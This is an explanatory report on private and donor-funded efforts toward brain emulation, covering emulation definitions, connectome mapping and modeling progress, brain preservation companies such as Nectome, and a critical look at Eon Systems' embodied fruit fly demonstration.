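# Private and philanthropic groups as first movers in brain emulation

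## What brain emulation requires and what counts as being first

Brain emulation means running a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a brain, so that the model behaves as the brain would and for the same reasons. Researchers have wiring maps and partial models of a few small animals, but they have mapped only one fragment of the human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly toward emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighboring specialties are included.

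Companies, donor-funded laboratories and nonprofit organizations do a good part of the work on brain emulation. If a company showed a working emulation of a mouse and no government had a program to build one, officials would have to decide whether to buy the company, restrict what it may publish, start a rival program or leave it alone. At least one company, Eon Systems, intends to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In 2026 the start-up joined a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body. How seriously a government should take such an announcement depends on what the company would actually have built.

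### Emulation and simulation

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, two Oxford researchers, distinguished simulation from emulation in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction. A simulation matches the outputs of the system it models, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches those outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". For example, a modeler can treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires, or can follow the ions that pass through its membrane. A model that is an emulation at the coarser level may miss a good deal at the finer one.

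Their illustration is a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the text's statistical patterns and may imitate the author's style and opinions convincingly. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary holds too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. Brain recordings hold more, but they may also be insufficient on their own. Stanford scientists plan a "digital twin" of the human brain and expect to spend five years collecting its training data, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such a twin could predict brain activity well and still be a simulation rather than an emulation, unless its parts also correspond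 to the brain's circuits.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "minimal brain emulation" to define which models qualify. The web edition of their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists five requirements. The model must cover approximately all neurons; follow an accurate connectome, which is a map of the neurons and of the synapses, or contact points, between them; distinguish types of cell; represent each neuron at least as a point; and run on the time scale at which neurons fire. A model that meets all five is only a candidate, and researchers measure its faithfulness separately by comparing its predictions with data from the living animal.

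The five requirements leave out learning and neuromodulation, the chemical signaling that changes how whole circuits respond. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons argues that any viable emulation needs both. The meaning of "whole brain" also varies, from 90 percent of the neurons in the original report to 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume in the web edition. The best-known model of the fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, has enough neurons for the first threshold but not the second. It has 127,400 by the count in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), about 91 percent of the 139,255 in the complete female brain. Shiu is a co-author of the survey and holds equity in Eon Systems, whose fly model builds on his, so one of the people who set the thresholds has a financial interest in who meets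 them, although the stricter version excludes his own model. The field has no standard test of success, so whoever first claims to have emulated a mammal brain will also have to argue for a definition of emulation.

### Recording, mapping and modeling

An emulation needs recordings of neurons at work, a map of how they connect, and a model that combines the two.

Recording has to happen in a living animal. Electrodes detect individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses most neurons use to signal, with millisecond precision, but they record only hundreds to a few thousand cells. In calcium imaging, researchers engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This method can record about a million cells in the mouse cortex but is too slow to resolve many spikes. Modelers use such recordings to set the strengths and speeds that a wiring map does not reveal, and they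 hold other recordings back to test the result. Recordings alone often leave several settings equally plausible, so Zanichelli and colleagues also want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off with light and measure what follows. At the time of their survey, no one had individually recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

Mapping, by contrast, destroys the brain. Researchers fix it chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometers thick, image the sections with electron microscopes and trace each neuron through the stack with software. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, and people have to find and correct these errors, which is called proofreading. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. He says PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, cuts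 this labor about eightyfold by rejecting reconstructions that do not look like real neurons. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, instead tags each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighbors apart by color. The largest finished map by number of neurons is that of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain, who worked on that map at Google, write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that verifying a fly map still takes years of human effort.

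Modeling turns these data into equations for each neuron, which the modeler links according to the map. Embodiment then connects the model to a virtual or robotic body, so that it receives sensory input and produces movement that researchers can compare with the animal's. The main obstacle is a lack of data to set the model's parameters, rather than raw computing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse-scale model would need one to two terabytes of memory and a human-scale model about a thousand times that, with memory and the links between chips as the bottlenecks.

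The shortage will be worst in mammals, because mapping scales better than recording. Researchers can image dead tissue for as long as they need, but they must record activity while the animal is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn in small animals how structure determines function, and then to infer function in larger brains from their structure and molecular markers. The first step requires wiring and activity data from the same animal. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* project, a collaboration with Harvard and Google, has collected both from one young zebrafish. Nobody has yet shown that the inference works in mammals, but a company that announced a mouse emulation in the next few years would almost certainly be relying on it.

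### From worm to human

| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map, late 2026 | Largest recording of single neurons | Most complete model | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, about ten individuals | about half of all neurons | basic movement in a virtual body | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 to 140,000 | whole brain, in draft | about 80 percent of the brain | selected circuits and behaviors | Zanichelli and colleagues; Janelia |
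| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | brain and nerve cord, both sexes | tens of thousands of neurons | whole brain, for feeding and grooming | Zanichelli and colleagues; Januszewski and Jain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2 percent of the brain | about 1 million neurons | about 50,000 neurons of visual cortex | Zanichelli and colleagues; Schons |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 mm³, about a millionth of the brain | tiny samples in clinical settings | full neuron count, estimated wiring | Zanichelli and colleagues; Schons |

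The standard objection to optimism about brain emulation is the worm C. elegans. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, but no model yet reproduces the full range of its behavior, partly because of its biology. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because some of them travel outside the synapses. Schons replies that the worm is a harder test than it seems. He says its body twists faster than tracking software can follow, so recordings from freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons, and that some larger animals are easier to film. His reply explains the delay, but the finding that a wiring map alone can mislead still stands.

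Progress since 2025 has been quickest in the fly. Besides the male map, a team led by Harvard and Princeton laboratories published the brain and nerve cord of an adult fly in June 2026 (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*). By October, engineers had fitted a connectome of 166,700 neurons onto a single reprogrammable chip (*FPGAFly*, 2026), and another group had produced sensorimotor behavior from a connectome without training it (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, 2026). The models are still shallow. In the feeding test of the 2024 model, for example, Shiu's team silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere. A network with real wiring is also not necessarily an emulation. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) kept the fly's connections but trained the strength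 of each one until the network could add two-digit numbers, which shows nothing about how a fly behaves.

The zebrafish map is still a draft. Janelia expects that finishing it will take about 35 person-years of proofreading, and asks outside users of the early data not to submit papers before December 2027.

Researchers have traced more than half a billion connections in a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, although Schons notes that proofreading is still under way. The map links this wiring to activity recorded while the mouse watched video clips (Princeton University, 2025). The whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger, and CONNECTS, the American program continuing the work, will need many years to map it, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Schons reports that the program aims to map a thirtieth of the brain by 2028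 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. A model presented as a mouse brain may well arrive before that map. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) considers a "coarse-grained" twin of all 70 million neurons feasible within five years, but such a twin would not qualify as a minimal emulation without an accurate connectome.

The human fragment is half the size of a grain of rice, and its data fill 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. By 2025, annotators had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. It simulated about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of natural speed. But according to Schons, the researchers extrapolated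 the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

### Who does the work

A group counts as private if no government directs it, even if it has received public grants. Private groups differ in who controls them. A company such as Eon answers to its investors. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, funds the Janelia laboratory campus and can change its direction quickly. In June 2026 Janelia decided to phase out its rodent projects in favor of *Danionella*, a fish that stays transparent as an adult, and gave the affected laboratories about three years to leave (McMurray, 2026, *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*). E11 Bio is a focused research organization, a nonprofit set up much like a start-up to spend a few years building one tool or dataset. Advocacy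 nonprofits mainly promote the goal and raise money for it. Government agencies, above all the National Institutes of Health (NIH), fund laboratories and coordinate some of them.

Most large projects combine several of these, since few organizations have all the animals, microscopes, tracing software and proofreaders they need. Janelia led the male fly map with Google as a partner, and a laboratory of Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council co-led the research, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. In the NIH's mouse project, Google Research contributes computing and analysis to a public program and takes no NIH money. Eon's fly model uses a connectome whose distribution the NIH supports. A private lead in emulation would therefore depend partly on public science, and the useful question about any project is who can stop or redirect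 it. A government can also pay for much of the groundwork without having an emulation program, because the agencies fund maps to understand the brain and leave building a running model to others.

### Five ways to be first

A group could be the first to preserve a human brain well enough that someone might later read its structure. This requires chemistry and storage, but no recordings of brain activity or model of the brain. Researchers can inspect tissue samples under a microscope, but nobody can confirm that the preserved structure is sufficient for an emulation until someone builds one from it.

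The first connectome of a whole mammal brain, most likely a mouse's, requires only mapping. Publicly funded groups are in a strong position to produce it, and outsiders can check the result against the images. E11 Bio could help finish such a map without ever building a model. Janelia, which has two of the most important small-animal maps to its credit, is moving away from mammals altogether.

Far more would have to go right for the first mammal emulation. It needs the map, enough activity data and a tested way to infer function from structure. Schons places a convincing mouse model in the 2030s on optimistic assumptions, and allows for ten further years of error. Eon's two-year plan is well ahead of that estimate. If Eon reported success, a government would have good reason to ask which definition the company was using.

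His optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. He expects the early models to be generic because researchers will have to pool data from many individuals, so the first human emulation would probably not be a copy of any particular person. That would disappoint people who hope to return as themselves, but would matter much less to a state interested in human-level labor or research.

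Being first to run many copies depends largely on hardware. Schons estimates that a model of a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would occupy about 20,000 graphics processors and still run slowly, so a thousand copies would need 20 million. The laboratory that solved the scientific problem might own very few processors. A cloud company or a government with large data centers could overtake that laboratory as soon as it obtained the model, whether by license, purchase, compulsion or theft.

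## Brain preservation companies

Preserving a brain is the only one of the five ways to be first that requires neither a map nor a model, and the only one that companies already sell. Nectome, a start-up in the Portland area, offers to chemically preserve a terminally ill customer's brain minutes after death and keep it cold until someone learns to read it. Two nonprofits, Alcor in Arizona and the Cryonics Institute in Michigan, have stored people at much lower temperatures for about fifty years. None of the three is building an emulation, so any lead they have comes from holding the brains that others would need.

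### The argument for preserving now

Brain preservation companies hold that memories and personality lie in lasting physical structure, meaning the synapses and the molecules around them, rather than in momentary electrical activity. As evidence, Nectome's founder, Aurelia Song, cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation, and points out that studies have not found neurological changes afterward. If memories survive such a pause, they do not depend on continuous activity. This does not show that anyone could read them from a still brain, because these patients' living cells restart by themselves.

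If a brain's structure does hold the person, nothing is lost by storing a well-fixed brain, so a company can preserve people today and leave others to build the scanner and emulator later. In *Huge leap for brain preservation*, Nectome's chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, describes the team as "agnostic towards the type of revival methods", which might be digital or biological. Song nevertheless has close ties to the emulation field, as a co-founder of and adviser to Eon Systems, the start-up behind the embodied fly model. She also expects impressive emulations within a decade to persuade the public that preservation works.

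Song wants preservation to meet a standard that scientists can check now. The tissue must be "connectomically traceable", meaning that someone with three-dimensional images of it could follow each synapse back to the neurons it joins. Traceability tests only structure, so a brain could pass and still lack something an emulation needs.

### How aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation works

Conventional cryonics depends on cryoprotectants, antifreeze chemicals that replace water in the tissue so that ice does not form. They cross poorly from the blood into the brain and draw water out of it, so the brain shrinks. Neuroscientists have long used fixation with aldehydes such as formaldehyde, which quickly holds tissue in place but does not by itself protect it from ice. In 2015 Song and Greg Fahy, a cryobiologist at the company 21st Century Medicine, published a method that combines the two, fixing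 the brain first so that it can withstand the slow entry of the cryoprotectant.

The operator first flushes the blood out of the vessels, because clots would block the smallest ones, and then sends glutaraldehyde through them. Glutaraldehyde bonds neighboring proteins to each other and stops the cells' chemistry almost at once. Fight Aging!'s *Large Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Won Using a Method of Vitrifixation* makes clear that this amounts to death by current medical standards. Next, the operator opens the blood-brain barrier, the lining that keeps most substances out of the brain, and raises the concentration of cryoprotectant over several hours. In the last step of the original version, Song cooled the brain until the fluid in it turned to glass. Nectome now plans to store bodies at about −32 °C, where the cryoprotectant prevents freezing and ordinary industrial freezers are enough.

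Cold slows chemical decay. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule that reaction rates halve with every 10 °C drop in temperature. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports Nectome's own estimate that key molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1 percent over roughly 6,000 years at about −35 °C. By the halving rule, that is equivalent to about 130 years at room temperature. Brain banks' experience is shorter. According to *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, fixed tissue keeps its shape for years or decades at room or refrigerator temperature, although antibodies gradually lose the ability to recognize some of its molecules. Several centuries of stable shape at −35 °C therefore looks plausible, but 6,000 years is an untested projection.

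### The pig experiments

Song's original procedure began while the animal was alive and unconscious, and the fixative killed it. Assisted-dying laws do not allow a company to do this to a person, so Song spent 2018 to 2025 adapting the method to a body whose heart has already stopped. Without oxygen, the capillaries quickly narrow and clots form, so fluid cannot get through even when a pump restores the pressure. Her team responded by giving a blood thinner before death and shortening the surgery, which took 22 minutes on a pig in 2021 and has since taken as little as four and a half minutes.

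Nectome posted the results as a preprint in March 2026. Song and her colleagues Anna LaVergne and Wróbel chose pigs because their circulation and brain anatomy resemble a human's. Brains kept their fine structure when blood washout began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest and showed clear cellular breakdown when it began closer to 18, according to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026). The team calls the first 14 minutes the "perfusability window". For customers, Nectome sets a stricter limit of 12 minutes, which it had worked out in rats.

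Future Timeline reports that, under the electron microscope, the successful samples had intact membranes and mitochondria and clearly defined synapses, and that the researchers could trace the branches of neurons through three-dimensional images. The abstract, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, goes further and claims "connectomically traceable whole brains". Nobody can yet image an entire pig brain at electron-microscope resolution, so the claim extrapolates from small samples. Light microscopy supports it by showing, at much lower resolution, that the fluids reached large areas. The team did not test for memory or any other function, and could not have in fixed tissue.

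The study was also small. One critic who read the preprint counted five pigs. In his account, the first two preservations failed because the team had misplaced a cannula, the tube that carries fluid into the vessels, and the other three succeeded, the last after a delay of 14 minutes. If that is right, the boundary rests on very few animals, and the misplaced tube may explain part of the damage that the team attributes to delay. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, a 2026 review by Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, notes that published estimates of the limit range from about 10 to 30 minutes and that nobody had systematically examined the evidence for it. Wróbel also co-wrote that review, so the field still lacks a measurement of the window by a group with no stake in it.

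Outsiders have also examined Song's work. In 2018 she and Fahy won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for a pig brain she had fixed at 21st Century Medicine under the original laboratory conditions. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund, later watched Song preserve a rat five minutes after its heart had stopped. Song kept one half of the brain at −32 °C and the other in an oven at 60 °C for twelve hours, which she equates to at least a week at room temperature. Critch picked slices at random, had a laboratory in Berkeley image them and consulted neuroscientists. He concluded that both halves were traceable and recommended a $550,000 investment, which Nectome received. Few start-ups submit to such a check, but it covered only one rat, preserved after a delay well inside the window.

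The pigs were young and healthy, but the human customers will be terminally ill and often old, with narrowed arteries. In Oregon the patient must swallow the medication, and death sometimes takes hours, during which the brain may already be short of oxygen. Song has worked on more than ten donated human bodies, but Nectome has not yet met its own standard in a human. The best result came from a 46-year-old man with the nerve disease ALS, whose body she perfused about 90 minutes after death. Some regions of his brain received no fixative. Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who started the Brain Preservation Foundation, looked at images from a better region and did not think it was traceable.

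### Nectome's history and its offer in Oregon

Song and Michael McCanna founded Nectome around 2016. It raised about $2 million in its first years from investors and federal grants. The grants database Grantome lists a small-business award from the National Institute of Mental Health for technology to prepare whole brains for nanoscale imaging. The application described customers such as drug companies and brain banks, and the preservation of tissue for centuries, but its summary did not mention reviving anyone.

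The company became widely known in March 2018 through MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*. It had no service to sell, but people could join a waiting list for a refundable $10,000 deposit. Song told the magazine that "product-market fit is people believing that it works." Korosec (2018), in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*, reported more than $200,000 in deposits and named Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, among the depositors. The MIT Media Lab ended its subcontract with the company within weeks of the MIT Technology Review article. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance* (2019), Song described the people on the list as 30 "early supporters" of her research and said she had promised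 them nothing. During the pandemic the company shrank to Song alone, who kept practicing on pigs and donated bodies.

Nectome's current offer relies on Oregon's Death With Dignity Act, which lets a doctor prescribe life-ending medication to a competent adult with less than six months to live if a second doctor agrees. The law also covers patients from other states and countries. A customer would spend a few days with family at a house run by the company, then take medication prescribed by an independent doctor. Surgery could begin only after a clinician declared death. Customers must also donate their bodies for research. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Major leap towards reanimation after death as mammal's brain preserved*, Wróbel says the company would then keep the body "essentially indefinitely", in the hope that someone could one day reconstruct the person.

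Nectome set its price at $250,000. Until the end of April 2026, it also sold preservations in advance for $100,000 and a $20,000 card that takes 10 percent off the price immediately and another 9 points each year, so a holder who waits ten years pays nothing more. Buyers bear the risk that the company fails before the preservation takes place. For each customer, Nectome intends to put about a hundred years of storage costs into a fund that a separate nonprofit will manage. In the spring of 2026, that nonprofit did not yet exist, and the fund was empty because Nectome had preserved no human customers. Its first commercial order was for a dog. In May, Hoodline reported that Nectome still planned to preserve its first human volunteers in the coming months.

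### Cryonics providers

Alcor and the Cryonics Institute mostly respond to unscheduled deaths, and their teams may start work hours or even days after the heart stops. Neither Arizona nor Michigan permits assisted dying, so the two organizations cannot easily schedule preservations at their own facilities. Each has preserved roughly 250 people. Alcor charges about $200,000 for a whole body or $80,000 for a head and sends a standby team, while the Cryonics Institute charges about $28,000 and does not send one. The quality of preservation is also disputed. Since 2005 Alcor has used a cryoprotectant called M22. In rabbits, M22 prevented visible ice but shrank the brain enough to "distort and obscure neuroanatomical detail", according to an abstract that Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Human samples in the same study contained mostly intact cells and synapses, and diluting the M22 restored the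 normal shape of some neurons. But the samples came from one 73-year-old cancer patient, as *Honey, I Shrunk the Brain* points out, and the researchers have not yet published the data behind their claim that they can wash out all the M22 without damage.

Sparks Brain Preservation, in Salem, Oregon, is a closer competitor to Nectome. It began offering preservation with aldehydes around 2015, for a time with Song as a consultant, and says it has preserved 21 people and 11 pets. It charges between $36,000 and $59,000 and accepts people who have been dead for days, in some cases removing the brain and immersing it in formaldehyde. Sparks has published images of well-preserved tissue, but no independent group appears to have confirmed that its brains are traceable throughout. Sparks is ahead of Nectome in storing fixed human brains, but neither company has shown that it has stored one that scientists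 could map in full.

### Objections

The most basic objection is that nobody knows how to read a preserved brain. MIT Technology Review noted in 2018 that there was no evidence that memories could be found in dead tissue, and the pig study did not provide any. The companies reply that storage gives researchers time to solve this problem, which is fair as long as the information is there. But nobody can record the neurons of a preserved brain at work, so a future team would have to infer all of its activity from structure and molecular markers, a step still unproven in mammals. Better storage can help Nectome's customers only if that step works.

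A related worry is that fixation loses molecular detail. Song replies that her method retains nearly all the proteins, fats and nucleic acids, and cites measurements in which fixed tissue yielded the same proteins as fresh tissue. Those measurements pool the contents of many cells, so they suggest that the proteins survive, but not that a future scanner could tell which proteins sat at a particular synapse or in what chemical state. Aldehydes also do not bind fats directly, and people at Nectome expect fats to shift first as the preserved tissue ages. How serious this is depends on how much detail an emulation needs, which nobody yet knows.

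Other critics object to selling hope to the dying. Ethicists quoted by Hoodline warn that a commercial service tied to assisted dying could strain the purpose of Oregon's law and make consent harder to judge. Nectome answers that it does not prescribe the medication, that its customers must already qualify under the law, and that it will interview them to check that they understand the risks. Oregon's legislators designed the law's safeguards to check that a patient is dying and competent, not to detect the influence of a sales claim. Because the product works only if the customer schedules death, a patient who would otherwise have waited might choose an earlier date to protect the brain from further illness.

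Wróbel says that Nectome "may be able to preserve all the information needed for revival", but Song has told prospective customers that the company already has the evidence that it preserves all this information. The pig study supports at most Wróbel's claim. Even a successful reconstruction might not satisfy the customer, since some outside scientists argue that the result would be a different entity with the dead person's memories.

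### How far ahead a stored brain puts its owner

*Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* reports that brain banks around the world take in many thousands of brains a year for research. A human connectome would need a much rarer kind of donation, a whole brain fixed within minutes of cardiac arrest from someone who had agreed to its reconstruction. People usually donate to brain banks to help research on disease, and probably few have considered whether they would accept being run as a computer model. Nectome plans to ask its customers whether they would accept this, whether they would want to be among the first or to wait, and which countries they would never want their remains to enter. If regulators required explicit consent to emulation, a small private collection could be more useful than a large public one.

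That advantage would be easy to copy. Song has published her method, and she first practiced the pig surgery in the back of a converted truck. A university hospital with willing patients could build a similar collection. This would be easier in Canada and the Netherlands than it is for Nectome, because doctors there are allowed to inject the medication themselves, which shortens the period of low oxygen that is a concern in Oregon. A public program could also record volunteers' brain activity in the months before death, which would provide data that Nectome's customers will lack. Even a generic first emulation, built from several people's data, would gain more from a few such volunteers than from a hundred brains with no recordings.

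The preservation companies have no way to use the brains they store. Nectome's NIH award was for preparing whole brains for imaging, which would have given it part of the scanning process, but it now offers only preservation and storage. On Schons's optimistic date, a brain that Nectome fixed in 2027 would wait about twenty years before anyone could emulate a human being, and it could well wait until the end of the century. Nectome would have to survive that long or find a successor to take over its customers. Whoever had custody of the brains at that point would hold the useful asset, which might be the planned nonprofit, another cryonics organization or a government that had taken control of the store.

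## Start-ups and donor-funded laboratories that map and model brains

Emulating a stored brain would require a way to map it and a model to run. Start-ups and donor-funded laboratories are working on both, although most of them aim to understand the brain or treat its diseases. Eon Systems is the main exception, because it aims to emulate a human brain. In March 2026 its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

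### The case for an engineering pipeline

The builders argue that emulation has become an engineering job. Microscopes, tracing software and neuron models already exist, so they think the remaining work is to connect them, run them at scale and lower the cost per neuron. They also argue that a team of engineers who stay together for years should do this better than a succession of doctoral students who each need a publishable result. The 2026 essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* quotes Eon's stated mission as "solving brain emulation as an engineering sprint, not a decades-long research program".

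The White House accepts part of this argument. Its report *Science: A New Golden Age*, excerpted in Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026), says that mapping a mammal's wiring requires a lasting engineering team that can hire from industry, because fragmented academic grants cannot support data collection on that scale. It also calls the map a public good whose benefits no single biotechnology company could fully capture. That is a reason to prefer focused research organizations to start-ups for mapping. These nonprofits typically begin with $50 million to $100 million and pursue fixed milestones for five to seven years. A company needs something to sell, and a model may be easier to sell than a map that others will publish for free. Neurotech Futures produced its article with a project of Protocol Labs, Eon's lead investor, so its enthusiasm for private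 builders is not impartial.

The male fruit fly connectome, which appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, supports the argument as far as mapping goes. According to Wired-GOV's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the team cut the brain and nerve cord into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year, repeatedly scanning the surface of each piece and shaving off a thin layer. The work was industrial in scale, but charitable and public laboratories ran it with Google as a partner, and no start-up was involved.

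The argument is weaker for modeling. A fly has thousands of types of neuron, and each type turns inputs into outputs in its own way. To learn how, a researcher usually has to guide a glass electrode into a single neuron without killing it, then repeat the experiment for the next type. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* predicts that this work will take years more before anyone can truthfully claim to have uploaded a fly. More microscopes would not speed it up much.

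### Eon's money, people and plan for a mouse

Eon Systems is a small company in San Francisco. On its home page, it invites visitors to follow along "as we emulate the first human brain" and says its purpose is to help people flourish in a world with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It also promises the world's largest connectome. Eon is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Protocol Labs led its $3.5 million seed round, which closed in December 2025 according to *Муха на экране*, a Russian overview of the project in Троицкий вариант.

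Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, has founded three companies and previously worked on DNA sequencing. Philip Shiu, first author of the 2024 fly model, leads much of the science. Untapped Ventures, a venture capital firm in the seed round, listed Aurelia Song of Nectome as chief science officer. The advisers include the geneticist George Church, the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap. Shiu, an Eon shareholder, co-wrote the 2025 survey, which, like the roadmap, defines emulation.

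Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain next, mapping the wiring with expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that light microscopes can show details otherwise too small to see. According to Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI*, the company is also collecting calcium and voltage recordings from living tissue. In March 2026 Eon announced a two-year target, which falls in early 2028, about when the American public program hopes to have mapped a thirtieth of the mouse brain.

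Untapped Ventures, an investor in Eon, made a serious error in its public case for this schedule. It wrote that the Allen Institute and Princeton had recently completed a map of the mouse brain, with about 75 million neurons, but they had mapped only a cubic millimeter, or about 0.2 percent of the brain. This error makes two years seem far more reasonable than it is. The firm also expects AI to cut the cost of proofreading a thousandfold. If that saving applied to Schons's estimate of 40 hours per mouse neuron, proofreading the brain's 70 million neurons would still take 2.8 million hours, or about 700 people working full time for two years. Eon could finish sooner by using an incomplete or uncorrected map, but the result would not meet the survey's requirements for a minimal brain emulation.

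### What was in the fly demonstration

On March 7, 2026, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross released a video in which a virtual fly walks around a sandpit, stops to clean itself and eats a slice of banana, while points of light flicker in an image of its brain. Within a couple of days, Andregg posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical note released afterward, describes the work as "an integration effort" that joins existing models of the brain and the body.

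The wiring came from FlyWire, the map of a female fly's brain that an international consortium published in 2024. Davi Bock's laboratory, then at Janelia, had taken the 21 million images behind it, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The brain model was the one Shiu's team published the same year as the map. Each of its neurons adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the transmitter that software predicts for the sending neuron. Thresholds and time constants are the same for every neuron, since nobody has measured them cell by cell.

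A separate model by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, also from 2024, supplied activity for the visual system. The body was NeuroMechFly v2, from the Swiss technical university EPFL. Its makers built its shape from an X-ray scan of a real fly and gave it 87 joints. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* describes its virtual eyes and antennae. A general-purpose physics engine calculates the forces on the body.

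Eon's engineers linked Shiu's brain model to a simulated body in a feedback loop. When virtual dust collects on the antennae, for example, their software activates the model's touch-sensitive antennal neurons. Activity then spreads through the measured wiring for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. If it reaches certain descending neurons, which in a living fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the software treats this as an instruction to groom. A controller with the grooming movements already built in then moves the forelegs. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensors update and the cycle repeats.

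Eon controls steering, speed and feeding in much the same way, using the activity of two types of descending neuron for turning, a third type for forward speed and a motor neuron for the mouthparts. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they act in groups. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn their signals into leg movements, and Eon's model has none of these. Its walking controller is a slightly modified version of the one that came with the body, which engineers had trained to imitate real flies. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron should influence the body.

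The technical note compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. It describes the visual activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because that activity has little effect on what the fly does. It also acknowledges that the model mostly lacks hunger, learning and hormones, among other things, and that the results do not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's whole range of behavior.

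Wissner-Gross nevertheless called the demonstration the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to Futurism. A month earlier, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) had described a simulated body whose controller incorporated the fly's wiring. That work dealt with locomotion, while Eon's fly also grooms and feeds. The claim to be first therefore depends on the words "multiple behaviors" and on whether Shiu's model counts as an emulation.

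### The critics and Eon's reply

Critics object mainly that the video would look much the same without the brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests replacing the connectome with a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar and otherwise walk forward. The simulated body already has a routine for each of these behaviors, so any signal that starts the right one at the right moment will make it look like a fly. NeuroMechFly's developers had published a similar-looking video without a connectome. Janelia also has a virtual fly that walks and flies convincingly, controlled by an artificial neural network that copies recorded flies (Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*).

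The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, argues that a body with a built-in gait can hide a faulty brain model by turning noisy or badly timed signals into normal steps. It also says in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the test environment may offer only one sensible action at a time, so a viewer cannot tell whether the brain model is selecting the action. The foundation would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. One of its tests is whether the model reproduces the fly's internal compass, a group of neurons that tracks which way the animal is facing.

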